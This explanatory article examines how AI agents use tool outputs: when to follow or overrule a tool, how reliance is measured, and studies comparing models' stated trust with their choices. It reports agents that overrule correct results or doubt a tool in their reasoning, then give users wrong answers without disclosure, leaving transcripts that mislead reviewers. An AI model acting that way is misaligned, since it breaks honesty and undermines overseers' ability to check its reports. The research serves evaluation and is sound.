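# Consistency between what AI agents say they trust and how they use tool outputs

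## How an agent calls a tool, and four ways a disagreement can end

AI agents use tools such as calculators, search engines, programs that run code and checkers that test a result to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent's statements about a tool's reliability, its use of the tool's result and its report to the user can be inconsistent with one another, and researchers have begun to measure how often they are. Because the agent writes the answer, it can describe a calculator as reliable, receive the correct product from it and still give the user another number.

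The core of such an agent is a language model, a neural network that continues text. The model reads the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the numerical weights that determine those probabilities. It starts with very large collections of text, then uses narrower examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. On its own, a model only produces text, so it cannot look up a share price or run a program, though it can write a plausible sentence about the result of either.

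The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The guide calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has set the sequence of steps in advance. An agent also needs ordinary software around the model to pass messages back and forth and run the tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later Anthropic guide to testing, calls this software an "agent harness" and notes that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

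### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 47 × 86 and the agent has a calculator. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the user's question and a description of the calculator: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take. The model does not see the calculator's code.
2. The model writes a request, a short structured piece of text with the calculator's name and the input 47 × 86, and stops.
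3. The harness reads the request, runs the calculator and collects the tool return, which is whatever a tool sends back after a call: a number, a page of search results, a test verdict.
4. The harness adds the return to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model writes on from the lengthened text. It may write another request, in which case the cycle repeats, or a final answer.

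Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer documentation of the two largest American AI laboratories, describe nearly the same cycle, in which the model requests a call and the developer's program runs it and returns the result. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The steps are easier to see in an older format, which Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents. The model stopped at a marker that closed its request, the developer's program inserted the result between two other markers, and the model continued writing from there. For some tools, including web search, the company's own servers now run the cycle, possibly several times, before the developer receives anything. The response still contains a record of each call and return, but a developer can skip the record and read the answer.

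Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, write the cycle as a short recursion, for models that do mathematics with a Python interpreter. Let Q be the question and Tₜ the record after t rounds. In each round the model M writes some reasoning r and some code c, the execution environment E runs the code and produces an output o, and all three join the record:

(rₜ, cₜ) ~ M(Q, Tₜ₋₁)

oₜ = E(cₜ)

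Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ ∪ {(rₜ, cₜ, oₜ)}

The first line has a tilde, which means "drawn from", because the model's text is sampled from a probability distribution that depends on the question and the record so far. The second has an equals sign because the output is exactly what the code computes. When the rounds end, the model samples its final answer the same way it sampled its reasoning, and the tool outputs are among the things that influence the result. If the tool returns 4,042, that number will usually be very likely to appear in the answer, but nothing in the loop guarantees it.

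The controls that developers have over the loop don't change this. According to OpenAI's guide, a developer can require the model to call a tool, name the one it must call, restrict it to a few, or forbid calls altogether. A "strict" setting also holds the request to the prescribed format. These controls all act on the request. The guide's one sentence about the returned output is "The model will interpret that string as needed." One of its sample programs, which fetches a horoscope, adds the instruction "Respond only with a horoscope generated by a tool." But the model reads that instruction as text too, and it constrains the answer only as far as the model follows instructions. A developer who wants a guarantee that the reply matches the tool's output has to build it outside the loop, for instance with a line of code that copies the calculator's number straight into the reply.

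Calling a tool and using its result are separate acts, and an agent can manage the first and fail at the second. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), which tests tool use in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, separates the two steps. The model first sees a question with tools attached and may call one. The software then inserts a prepared result and turns off tool calling, so the model has to write an answer with that result available. A test that scored only whether the agent had made a valid call would give full marks to an agent that then ignored the result.

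### Four outcomes

An agent usually already knows something relevant when it receives a tool's output. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without outside information; the name comes from the model's parameters, or weights. It includes facts such as capital cities and the products of small numbers, and it goes out of date as the world changes after training. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes tools as a way to get information the model lacks and to do computations it may not manage alone. Sometimes a tool's output contradicts what the model already has. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" when supplied text contradicts parametric knowledge, and also when two supplied texts contradict each other. In mathematics, the output often contradicts a calculation the model has written out step by step rather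 than a stored fact. In both cases, the tool's answer differs from the one the model would have given without it.

47 × 86 is 4,042, but someone who adds the partial products 3,760 and 282 and forgets to carry from the tens column gets 3,942. Suppose an agent and a tool disagree, with one giving the right number and the other the wrong one. The agent can accept the tool's answer or overrule it, which means setting it aside and answering with something else. Since either the agent or the tool could be right, the disagreement can end in four ways.

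| Outcome | Model's own answer | Tool return | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right and followed | 3,942 | 4,042 | 4,042 |
| Tool right and overruled | 3,942 | 4,042 | 3,942 |
| Tool wrong and followed | 4,042 | 3,942 | 3,942 |
| Tool wrong and overruled | 4,042 | 3,942 | 4,042 |

The user gets the right number in the first and last rows and the wrong one in the middle two. An agent that always followed its tools would never overrule a correct output, but it would accept every wrong one. An agent that always kept its own answer would never accept a wrong output, but it would overrule every correct one it disagreed with. Advice to rely on tools more, or less, tends to reduce one error while increasing the other. The better choice in each case depends on which answer is more likely to be right.

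Both errors occur in practice. In one problem that Xu and colleagues examined, an agent had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. With u standing for x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has its minimum of 17 at u = 16. The agent's code returned 17, but the agent had reached 18 by its own reasoning and answered 18. Yang and colleagues found the reverse error when they altered search results before agents read them. Without a tool, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When the altered results named Albert II, a monkey that had reached space on an earlier flight without entering orbit, several models changed their answer to match.

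"Right" in the table means right as an answer to the user's question, so a tool can work perfectly and still be wrong. If the model types 47 × 68 by mistake, the calculator returns 3,196, which is the correct product of the wrong numbers. This problem is serious for code executors because the model writes the program they run, so a mistake in its reasoning can come back looking like outside evidence. A search engine can also work correctly and return an outdated page. A program that crashes returns an error message, but these wrong results arrive in the normal format without one. A wrong result like this is called a silent tool error.

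The table also leaves out some cases. The model and the tool may both be wrong, and then overruling the tool only replaces one wrong number with another. They may also agree, for example on 4,042. An observer then can't tell from the final answer whether the agent relied on the calculator, which is why experimenters who study reliance take care to create disagreements.

### What the agent says, does and reports

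The four outcomes describe what an agent does, which may not match what it says about a tool. Stated trust is what a model says, when asked or unprompted, about how reliable a source is. Revealed trust is how far the model's choices and answers follow that source. The distinction comes from economics, where answers to questionnaires often fail to predict behaviour. For example, house buyers say they want a large lot but buy a smaller one, and physicians may not prescribe the treatments they say they prefer.

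Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, applied the distinction between stated and revealed trust to language models. They measured stated trust by asking models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with a given task. They measured revealed trust by showing the models each one's past predictions and the actual outcomes, then having them bet on one of the two. The two measures gave opposite results. The models were choosing between advisers, not deciding how to use a tool's return inside the agent loop, but the same contrast applies there. An agent that describes its calculator as highly reliable and then answers 3,942 when the calculator returned 4,042 has high stated trust and, on that occasion, low revealed trust.

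Stated trust is what a model writes in reply to one sort of question, and revealed trust is what its choices show. Neither need involve a feeling or a belief. Bo and colleagues caution that language models do not hold beliefs and preferences in the way people do, and that their own set-ups only approximate the methods economists use to elicit stated and revealed preferences in humans. A gap between stated and revealed trust may arise simply because two prompts elicit different patterns from training.

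Disclosure means telling the user that a tool return conflicted with other evidence, or that the answer does not come from the tool. Any of the four outcomes can occur with or without it. For example, an agent that overrules a correct return might write, "The calculator gave 4,042, but my own working gives 3,942, and I have used that." The answer is wrong, but the user has both numbers and a reason to check them. If the agent instead writes "According to the calculator, 47 × 86 is 3,942", the answer is just as wrong and the user has no reason to check it. Similarly, an agent that accepts a wrong return can mention that its own working gave a different answer, or omit this.

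An agent that overrules a broken calculator and answers 4,042 without comment gives the user the right number, but doesn't warn them that the calculator is broken and could get the next calculation wrong. Doubt in the agent's reasoning doesn't count as disclosure unless it reaches the final message. Yang and colleagues found agents that questioned a tool's result in their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

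Developers give agents tools partly to make their work checkable. Anthropic considers it crucial that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, through tool results or code execution, so that they can assess their own progress. Programming suits agents well because automated tests can verify the code. People who supervise agents use the same evidence. They can compare the agent's final statement with the transcript, which is the full record of a run's tool calls, results and reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", though success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

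A reviewer who sees a calculator call in a transcript, followed by a number, will naturally assume the number came from the calculator. If the agent overruled the calculator's output without saying so, the call makes the answer seem credible even though the output doesn't support it. If the output was wrong and the agent followed it, the answer matches the recorded output, so a reviewer who compares the two won't find the error.

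## When an agent should follow a tool, and how its reliance is measured

An agent that overrules its calculator may be introducing an error or correcting one. Which is more likely depends on how often the calculator is right and how often the agent is right without it.

### The odds rule

Let a be the probability that the agent, working alone, answers a certain kind of question correctly. Let t be the probability that the tool's return is correct for the same kind of question. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that the tool fails no more often on the questions the agent gets wrong than on the others. Each question then falls into one of four cases:

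Both right: ta

Tool right, agent wrong: t(1 − a)

Agent right, tool wrong: a(1 − t)

Both wrong: (1 − t)(1 − a)

If the question has one right answer, a disagreement rules out the first case. The last case doesn't affect the choice. That leaves the middle two, so the odds that the tool rather than the agent is right are

t(1 − a) : a(1 − t)

The tool is the better choice when t(1 − a) > a(1 − t). Expanding both sides gives t − ta > a − ta, which simplifies to t > a. Without further evidence, the agent should therefore follow the tool exactly when the tool is more reliable than the agent is on its own.

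If a calculator has t = 0.999 and an agent has a = 0.90, then in 10,000 questions only the calculator is right on 999 and only the agent is right on 9. The odds favour the calculator by 111 to 1, so the agent should follow it. If a search engine's results are right 80% of the time, and the agent gets a certain kind of question right 95% of the time, then in 10,000 such questions only the search result is right on 400 and only the agent is right on 1,900. The odds for the search result are about 1 to 5, so the agent should keep its own answer. The same agent could therefore be right to follow the calculator and overrule the search engine in one conversation.

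The odds rule is the two-voter case of an older result about voting. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) revisits a 1982 theorem by Nitzan and Paroush on independent experts whose reliabilities are known. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. With two voters, the vote with the higher odds wins. With more, the odds of voters who agree are multiplied together. Suppose only two answers are possible, and an agent is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) while each search result is right 80% of the time (4 to 1). Two independent results against the agent have combined odds of 16 to 1, slightly too low to outweigh its answer, but three have odds of 64 to 1, so the agent should switch. When many different wrong answers are possible, independent sources seldom give the same one, so their agreement is stronger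 evidence than in the two-answer case.

### What 99% trust commits an agent to

Suppose an agent states that its calculator is right 99% of the time and that it is right 90% of the time by itself. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds are 11 to 1 that it is the calculator, so the agent should follow the calculator every time unless something distinguishes one disagreement from another. Over 1,200 such disagreements, an agent that always follows the calculator gets about 1,100 right. Another agent might follow it in only 99 out of 100, to match its stated accuracy, and pick the exceptions at random. That agent overrules the calculator 12 times. On average, it replaces 11 right answers with wrong ones and corrects one error, which leaves it with about 1,090 right.

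Psychologists call this mistake probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it pays off. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the standard example of two buttons, one of which pays on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while pressing it on only 70% of trials wins 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

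Whether an agent should follow a tool depends on the agent's own accuracy as well as the tool's. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time on some easy kind of sum, it should overrule a calculator that is right 99% of the time whenever the two disagree. Comparing what an agent says with what it does therefore requires both its stated confidence in its own answer and its stated trust in the tool.

### What shifts the odds

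A working tool can still give a wrong answer, so t can be much lower than the chance that the tool works properly. *Tools Fail* (2024) sets out three conditions for an accurate output: the input must be right, the tool must have the context it needs, and the tool itself must be right. With tools that always give the same output for the same input, such as code interpreters, most errors come from the input. If an agent sets up a calculation correctly 92% of the time, even a calculator that is 99.9% accurate gives the right answer only about 92% of the time. Its advantage over an agent with a = 0.90 then shrinks from about 10 percentage points to about 2.

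An implausible return also changes the answer, because t is an average over all returns and the agent is judging only one. 47 × 86 must be less than 50 × 90, or 4,500, so a return of 40,420 is wrong however good the calculator's record is. Most clues are weaker. If a feature is k times as common among wrong returns as among right ones, seeing it divides the odds in the tool's favor by k. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) gives figures for one such clue. Its software learns regularities from fault-free runs, such as that prices are positive, and flags returns that break them. In an audit on difficult tasks, it flagged 79.6% of the silently faulty returns and 1.39% of the sound ones, so a flag was about 57 times as common on a faulty return. A flag that informative would cut the odds in the calculator's favor from 111:1 to about 2:1.

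Shared errors, such as a misreading that the agent carries into its own program, don't change which of the two is the better choice when they disagree, but they do change the odds. If agent and tool are both wrong on a fraction b of questions, the tool alone is right on 1 − a − b and the agent alone on 1 − t − b. The first is still larger exactly when the tool is more accurate (t > a). With t = 0.95 and a = 0.90, independent errors give the tool odds of about 2 to 1. If both are wrong on 4% of questions, the odds become 6 to 1, because many of the tool's errors no longer show up as disagreements. Agreement, however, becomes less reliable. If the shared errors produce identical answers, about one agreed answer in 23 is wrong, compared with fewer than one in 170 under independence.

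A second check helps most when the first two sources are similarly reliable and the check is better than either. In the search example, an agent that keeps its own answer is right in 83% of the disagreements where one of the two answers is right. Suppose an independent third source can choose between the two answers and is right 99% of the time. If it agrees with the search result, the odds are about 21 to 1 in favor of that result. If it agrees with the agent, the odds are about 470 to 1 in favor of the agent's answer. By following the third source, the agent can be right in 99% of these disagreements, using one more call. The same check would not change the agent's choice in the calculator example, because the odds would still slightly favor the calculator, 111 to 99, even if the check contradicted it.

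A check is worth this much only if it is independent, and a repeated call often isn't. Yang and colleagues corrupted a code executor's output by multiplying every number it printed by a factor that stayed fixed throughout each problem. An agent that reran the program got the same wrong number, but it could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew. Agreement from a different language model is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on several collections of tests and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, more so when both models were generally accurate. In an extreme case, two models with no publicly stated relationship were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those.

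### When behaviour contradicts a statement

Overruling a tool's output once does not prove that an agent is inconsistent. Even when the odds are 111 to 1 in the tool's favor, the tool is wrong in about one such disagreement in 112, and the agent may have noticed something about the output that suggested this case was the exception. Its decision can have been reasonable even if the tool turns out to have been right.

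A pattern over many disagreements, however, can contradict an agent's stated trust. The agent in the earlier example puts its calculator's accuracy at 99% and its own at 90%. If those figures are correct, the agent is right in only 100 of 1,200 disagreements. It has reason to overrule the calculator only when its own answer is at least as likely to be right, so in the long run at least half of its overrulings should be correct. Since no more than 100 can be correct, it should overrule at most 200 times, or in one disagreement in six. This limit holds whatever clues the agent has, so an agent that overrules a third of the time contradicts its own figures. The same reasoning applies to an agent that follows a tool more often than its figures justify. If it puts a search engine at 80% and itself at 95%, it should follow the search engine in at most 35% of their disagreements, so following it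 in two thirds of them is inconsistent with those figures. The mismatch doesn't show whether the choices or the stated figures need correcting, because the agent may have chosen well and described the tool badly.

An agent can also follow a tool the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this fault from following too often or too rarely, for people who take advice from an AI system. They compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with those of one who must also follow the advice as often as the person does. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and an agent follows it in 70 picked at random and so gets 58 right. If the agent has no way to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, the best policy is to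 follow all 100 and get 70 right. The shortfall of 12 comes from following too rarely, and Guo and colleagues call it reliance loss. If the agent had clues that identified every wrong answer, it could have got all 100 right while still following 70 times. The shortfall of 42 would then come entirely from following in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Encouraging the agent to rely on the tool more would help only in the first situation.

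### Five measures of reliance

Experimenters rarely know t and a for each question, and they mostly count simpler things.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Runs in which the corrupted return appears in the final answer | Runs with a deliberately corrupted return |
| Override rate | The same | Such runs on questions the model answers correctly without the tool |
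| Result-ignore rate | Tasks in which the agent calls the tool but does not use what it returned | All tasks that need a tool |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the tool's output | All questions |
| Stated-to-revealed ratio | How often a model's ratings favour one source | Divided by how often its choices go to that source |

The adoption rate measures how often an agent adopts wrong tool outputs, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it does not establish overreliance. The agent may know nothing about last week's news, for example, and following the search engine is then the right policy even when the answer turns out to be wrong. The rate also depends on how believable the experimenters make the corrupted outputs. Because it covers only wrong outputs, an agent that ignored its tools completely would get a perfect 0%. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) raised this objection to earlier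 tests of how models handle misleading documents, because a model can excel at rejecting wrong text simply by disregarding all text.

The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model can answer without help, so named because the tool's answer displaces the model's own correct one. Yang and colleagues counted a question if the model got it right in at least two of three runs without the tool. Some questions may qualify by luck, since a model with an even chance of being right would meet this standard half the time. A high override rate shows that wrong returns cause errors the model could have avoided by working alone, but it doesn't show that the agent chose badly given what it knew. The experimenters corrupted every return in these runs, and the agent had no warning that the tool wasn't working normally. Under the odds rule, an agent that is right 99% of the time should still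 follow a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time, unless the return itself looks wrong, because the odds favor the calculator by about 10 to 1 when the two disagree.

The result-ignore rate, from Soni's ToolFailBench, measures the other error, in which an agent calls a tool and ignores the result. Its denominator includes tasks in which the agent never called the tool, so an agent that often skips the call has fewer chances to ignore a result. If an agent calls the tool on 400 of 750 tasks and ignores 40 results, the rate is 5.3%, although it ignored one result in ten. It is also hard to decide what counts as ignoring. A program that looks for the returned value in the answer can miss a faithful paraphrase, so Soni added two language models as judges and took the majority label. The results contradict values a model has probably learned, but Soni did not establish that each model held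 the competing value, so the rate does not show what an agent relied on when it ignored a result.

Agreement is easy to compute and easy to misread. An agent with a = 0.90 that never looked at its 99.9% calculator would still agree with it on about 90% of questions. For this reason Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level only over cases where the two recommendations differ. Even agreement that does come from reliance may be sensible. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a graph neural network, a model that here sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects using the citations between them. Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, matched the tool's label 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, while matching their own answers without a tool at most 37% of the time. Wang and Vemuri describe this as blind deference. But in all three groups of papers they tested,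 the tool was more accurate than the agent alone:

| Papers, by share of citation neighbours with the same subject | Tool alone | Agent without a tool | Odds for the tool, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 16% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Middle | 44% | 20% | 3.1 to 1 |
| High | 71% | 42% | 3.4 to 1 |

On those averages, the agent should have followed the tool nearly every time, but choosing case by case could have scored higher. A selector that picked a correct answer whenever any of three versions of the agent had one would have scored 66%, compared with 48% for the agent that followed the tool, but it would need to know the correct answers in advance. Wang and Vemuri also estimated what a selector could achieve using only information available at the time, such as the tool's stated confidence, and their highest estimate was 54%.

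The last measure compares what a model says with what it chooses. Bo and colleagues took the share of cases in which a model rated a human expert above an algorithm and divided it by the share in which it bet on the human. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. But the models saw the advisers' past predictions only when betting, and the human was the better adviser in half the trials. A model that always rated humans higher when it had no other information, and then always bet on the adviser with the better record, would score 2 without contradicting itself. The ratio also treats a rating of 51 against 50 the same as one of 90 against 10. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the different formats make direct comparison difficult. A stricter test would elicit a probability for each adviser and compare these with choices made with the same information.

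### Why experimenters also need runs without the tool

Measuring the override rate requires a no-tool baseline, which is the same model's answer to the same question with no tool available. Without one, an observer cannot tell which of the four outcomes a run belongs to. Suppose a corrupted calculator returns 3,942 for 47 × 86 and the agent answers 3,942. The agent may have given up a correct answer to follow the tool, or it may have made a carrying error and reached 3,942 on its own.

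Researchers who study how people use AI advice reached the same conclusion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which had people decide first, then see the advice and possibly revise their decision. Recording the first decision lets researchers measure both how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Neither rate can be computed from only how often people agree with the advice or how often they change their minds. The review also found that ratings of trust do not necessarily indicate whether people rely on the advice in the right cases.

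Wu and colleagues defined the equivalent pair of measures for language models. They asked each question first without a document and then with one. "Context bias" is the probability of a wrong final answer when the document is wrong and the model's first answer was right. "Prior bias" is the probability of a wrong final answer when the document is right and the first answer was wrong. A model that ignores every document does well on the first measure and badly on the second. They separately counted wrong final answers that matched neither the document nor the model's first answer. Llama-3 gave such an answer in 26% of the cases where only its first answer had been right.

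Experimenters can easily collect a baseline for a language model by asking the question in a fresh conversation. The baseline is still only an estimate of what the model would have answered without the tool, because models vary from run to run and the instructions may differ too. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the code executor in the runs that had one, and Wang and Vemuri told theirs to consult tools before answering. Some of the reliance they measured may be the agents following those instructions.

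### What final accuracy hides

Most tests of agents report how often the final answer is right. Suppose two agents are each right 96% of the time alone and have a tool that is also right 96% of the time, with independent errors. If one always follows the tool and the other never does, both score 96%. In 1,000 questions, the first accepts about 38 wrong returns on questions it would have got right, and the second overrules about 38 correct returns in favour of wrong answers. They need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from their scores. Overall scores for tool use can also hide differences. On Soni's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B called the tool and used its return properly in 79.3% and 79.0%, respectively, of the tasks that needed one. The Claude model ignored returns about twice as often as the Qwen model, which more often failed to call the tool at all.

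On longer tasks, an agent may fail after a tool returns a wrong value because the task was too hard anyway. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test built from online-shopping workflows, deals with this by stopping a recorded run at a chosen point and continuing it in three versions. The agent receives the correct value in one version, a plausible wrong value in another, and an open failure, such as an error message, in the third. Everything before that point is identical, so every agent meets the same error at the same moment. *RITE* defines retention as the success rate after plausible wrong values divided by the success rate after correct ones. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time after wrong values has a retention of 50% if it succeeds 60% of the time after correct ones, and about 94% if it succeeds 32% of the time. However, retention has the same weakness as the adoption rate.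 An agent that ignored the value would do equally well in both versions and score 100%, however poor its answers were.

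## What models say they trust, and what they then choose

People often say they trust an algorithm less than a human expert, and may refuse its advice even when that advice is better. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Bo and colleagues adapted two studies of this behavior in people to test language models. They based their test of stated trust on *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), which asked people how much they trusted algorithms and qualified humans with various tasks. Their test of revealed trust came from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which had people bet on a human's forecasts or an algorithm's and found that they avoided the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

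### Ratings and bets

The eight models came from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and the main results date from mid-2024. In the rating study, each model scored an algorithm and a suitable human expert, such as a pilot for flying a plane, on 27 tasks, 100 times per task. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by between 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.68 points (Llama-3-70B). Five of the eight rated the human higher on all 27 tasks, while the people in Castelo's study favoured the human on 77% of their tasks.

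The betting study used six tasks, including predicting heart disease, students' performance and whether an offender would reoffend. Each model saw ten predictions from each of two advisers, a human and an algorithm, and had $100 to bet. One adviser was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The human was more accurate in half the trials, so a perfect bettor would have bet on each equally often. The models favoured the algorithm on every task, betting on it 69.9% of the time for student performance and 69.6% for reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where 52.8% of bets went to the algorithm and 34.6% to the cardiologist, and the rest showed no preference.

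On the tasks common to both studies, every model favoured humans more often in its ratings than in its bets. The ratio of the share favouring humans in ratings to the share in bets ranged from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku, with a median of 2.62.

### Whether the two answers contradict each other

The models saw performance data only when they bet, so a model that rates cardiologists above algorithms in general can still sensibly bet on a particular algorithm that got nine of ten predictions right over a cardiologist who got five of ten. Ten predictions each is a small sample, but someone who started with no opinion about either adviser's accuracy should be about 97% sure after seeing these results that the algorithm is more accurate.

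This explanation works only for the trials in which the algorithm was stronger. In the others, the ratings and the record both favored the human, so a consistent model would have bet on the human nearly every time, but many did not. Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to the bets, and its coefficients imply that on a typical task the smaller models bet on the stronger human only about 31% of the time. The ratios support the same conclusion. A model that followed the records could score no more than 2, but at least four of the eight models scored 2.62 or more, so they placed no more than about 38% of their bets on humans.

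The models' preferences seem to come from the labels. In a check on two of the tasks, Bo and colleagues called both advisers algorithms, and the models as a group had no consistent preference for either. It is less clear that the bets measure trust. The heart-disease prompt begins "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", and a model might take the mention of the asker's own algorithm as a hint about which answer the asker wants. "Trust" can also cover more than accuracy. Someone might trust a probation officer more than a program to handle a case fairly and still expect the program to predict reoffending better.

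### The same studies on newer models

Bo and colleagues repeated both studies in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The average gap in ratings nearly vanished. Only GPT-5's gap was still statistically significant, and it favoured the algorithm. All six models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse.

Their bets also improved. Converting the coefficients of the two regressions into probabilities gives the following chances of backing the better adviser on a typical task:

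| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models' remaining lean towards algorithms was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). All six ratios were now below 1, the reverse of the earlier result, although for two of the models the difference could be due to chance. The difference in information could explain the whole gap for the newer models. A model that rates algorithms slightly higher when it knows nothing about their performance, and follows the record when it has one, would have a ratio below 1 without contradicting itself. The finding that models praise human experts and then bet against them therefore applies only to the 2024 models.

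### A fairer test for one tool

A stricter test of an agent with a calculator would give the agent the same information when it states what it trusts and when it chooses.

1. Collect multiplication problems and record the agent's answer to each with no tool available. Build a calculator that gives a wrong product at a set rate, and keep the problems on which it and the agent disagree.
2. Show the agent a problem, its own earlier answer, the calculator's return and a record of how often each has been right before. Ask for the probability that each answer is correct.
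3. In a fresh conversation, show the same text and ask only for the final answer.
4. In another, ask for the probabilities and then the answer, to find out whether stating them changes the choice.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with different track records, and with the calculator's returns attributed to a search engine or a colleague.

Two different products can't both be right, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. Suppose the agent puts 85% on the calculator's answer and 10% on its own. Under the odds rule, it should give the calculator's answer every time. If it does so in only 70 of 100 such conversations, its choices in the other 30 are inconsistent with its own probabilities, and missing information can't explain why.

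The experimenter would have to ask each question several times, because a model's stated probabilities vary between runs. An agent whose stated probability for the calculator varies between 40% and 60% will look inconsistent for that reason alone. The experimenter would also need separate track records for a search engine on different subjects, since the same engine can be excellent on historical dates and months out of date on share prices.

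### When the choice moves and the stated probability doesn't

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, ran a similar experiment, except that the models chose between answering and declining. Each of 12 models acted as an analyst's assistant and received a client's question, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth more in 30 days. Short-term price movements like this are close to coin flips. The model could give a probability, search the web first, or tell the client that no analysis could reliably settle the question. Aggarwal varied the market data supplied with the question and counted any decision to answer as a commitment.

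On 40 cases, the models committed 6.5% of the time with no data, 14.8% with two prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly moved, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% with no data to 7.7 points away with the full panel. Commitment dropped to 3.5% when the panel plainly belonged to a different asset, so the models were not responding to just any numbers.

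Aggarwal then tested whether the figures in the panel had to be true. In a second set of 24 cases, some panels contained only figures from another date for the same asset, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The models committed 36.8% of the time with these fabricated panels and 37.6% with genuine ones, compared with a baseline of 24.5%. Aggarwal sometimes calls the baseline "no panel", but the models did see a short panel with a price and a few indicators. The large rise to 54.0% came from genuine data. Fabricated data produced a smaller rise, about the same as genuine data produced in the same experiment.

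The averages do not show how much the 12 models differed. The three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect. They committed on 1.4% of the short panels, 40.3% of the genuine full panels and 40.3% of the fabricated full panels. Three other models committed almost every time, whatever data they had. Four never committed, although one of them mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software could not read.

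"Commitment" also includes forecasts close to even odds, such as telling the client "53%". When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the figure for the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the commitments were therefore close to even odds, which is consistent with believing that the odds are even. The panel's effect was on whether the model offered a forecast at all. In a separate run with six models whose weights anyone can download, 89% of commitments came with a statement that the model had almost no predictive edge.

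A polished tool output might likewise make an agent more willing to use it without making the agent say it is more reliable. Aggarwal's experiment doesn't establish this, because the panel didn't contradict any answer the models had reached themselves.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, including how far it should trust its tools. It groups tool results with documents and search results as "conversational inputs", which Claude should treat with good judgement. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. The document adds that Anthropic may give Claude separate guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability, and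 may not publish all such guidance.

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's equivalent document, deals mainly with instructions that appear inside tool outputs. In the October 2025 version, these instructions have no authority by default, so a model that finds a command in a web page should treat it as information. Whether the model should act on it depends partly on the source. An instructions file in the user's current folder deserves more trust than a stray file among the downloads, and "a random web page should not be trusted at all". Under the guidance on factual accuracy, a model that isn't confident enough in its answer should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer.

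OpenAI's honesty rules count deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. An agent that knowingly concealed a conflict between its answer and its calculator's output would probably break this rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec with one organised around five values. It introduced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

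Anthropic's advice about programming tools is a sensible default when the tool is more accurate than the model. But its only exception is for faulty tools, which doesn't cover a working interpreter that runs a mistaken program. The advice also omits the model's own accuracy, which matters as much as the tool's under the odds rule. OpenAI treats the model's confidence as a factor in whether to call a tool, but not in whether to accept the tool's answer over the model's.

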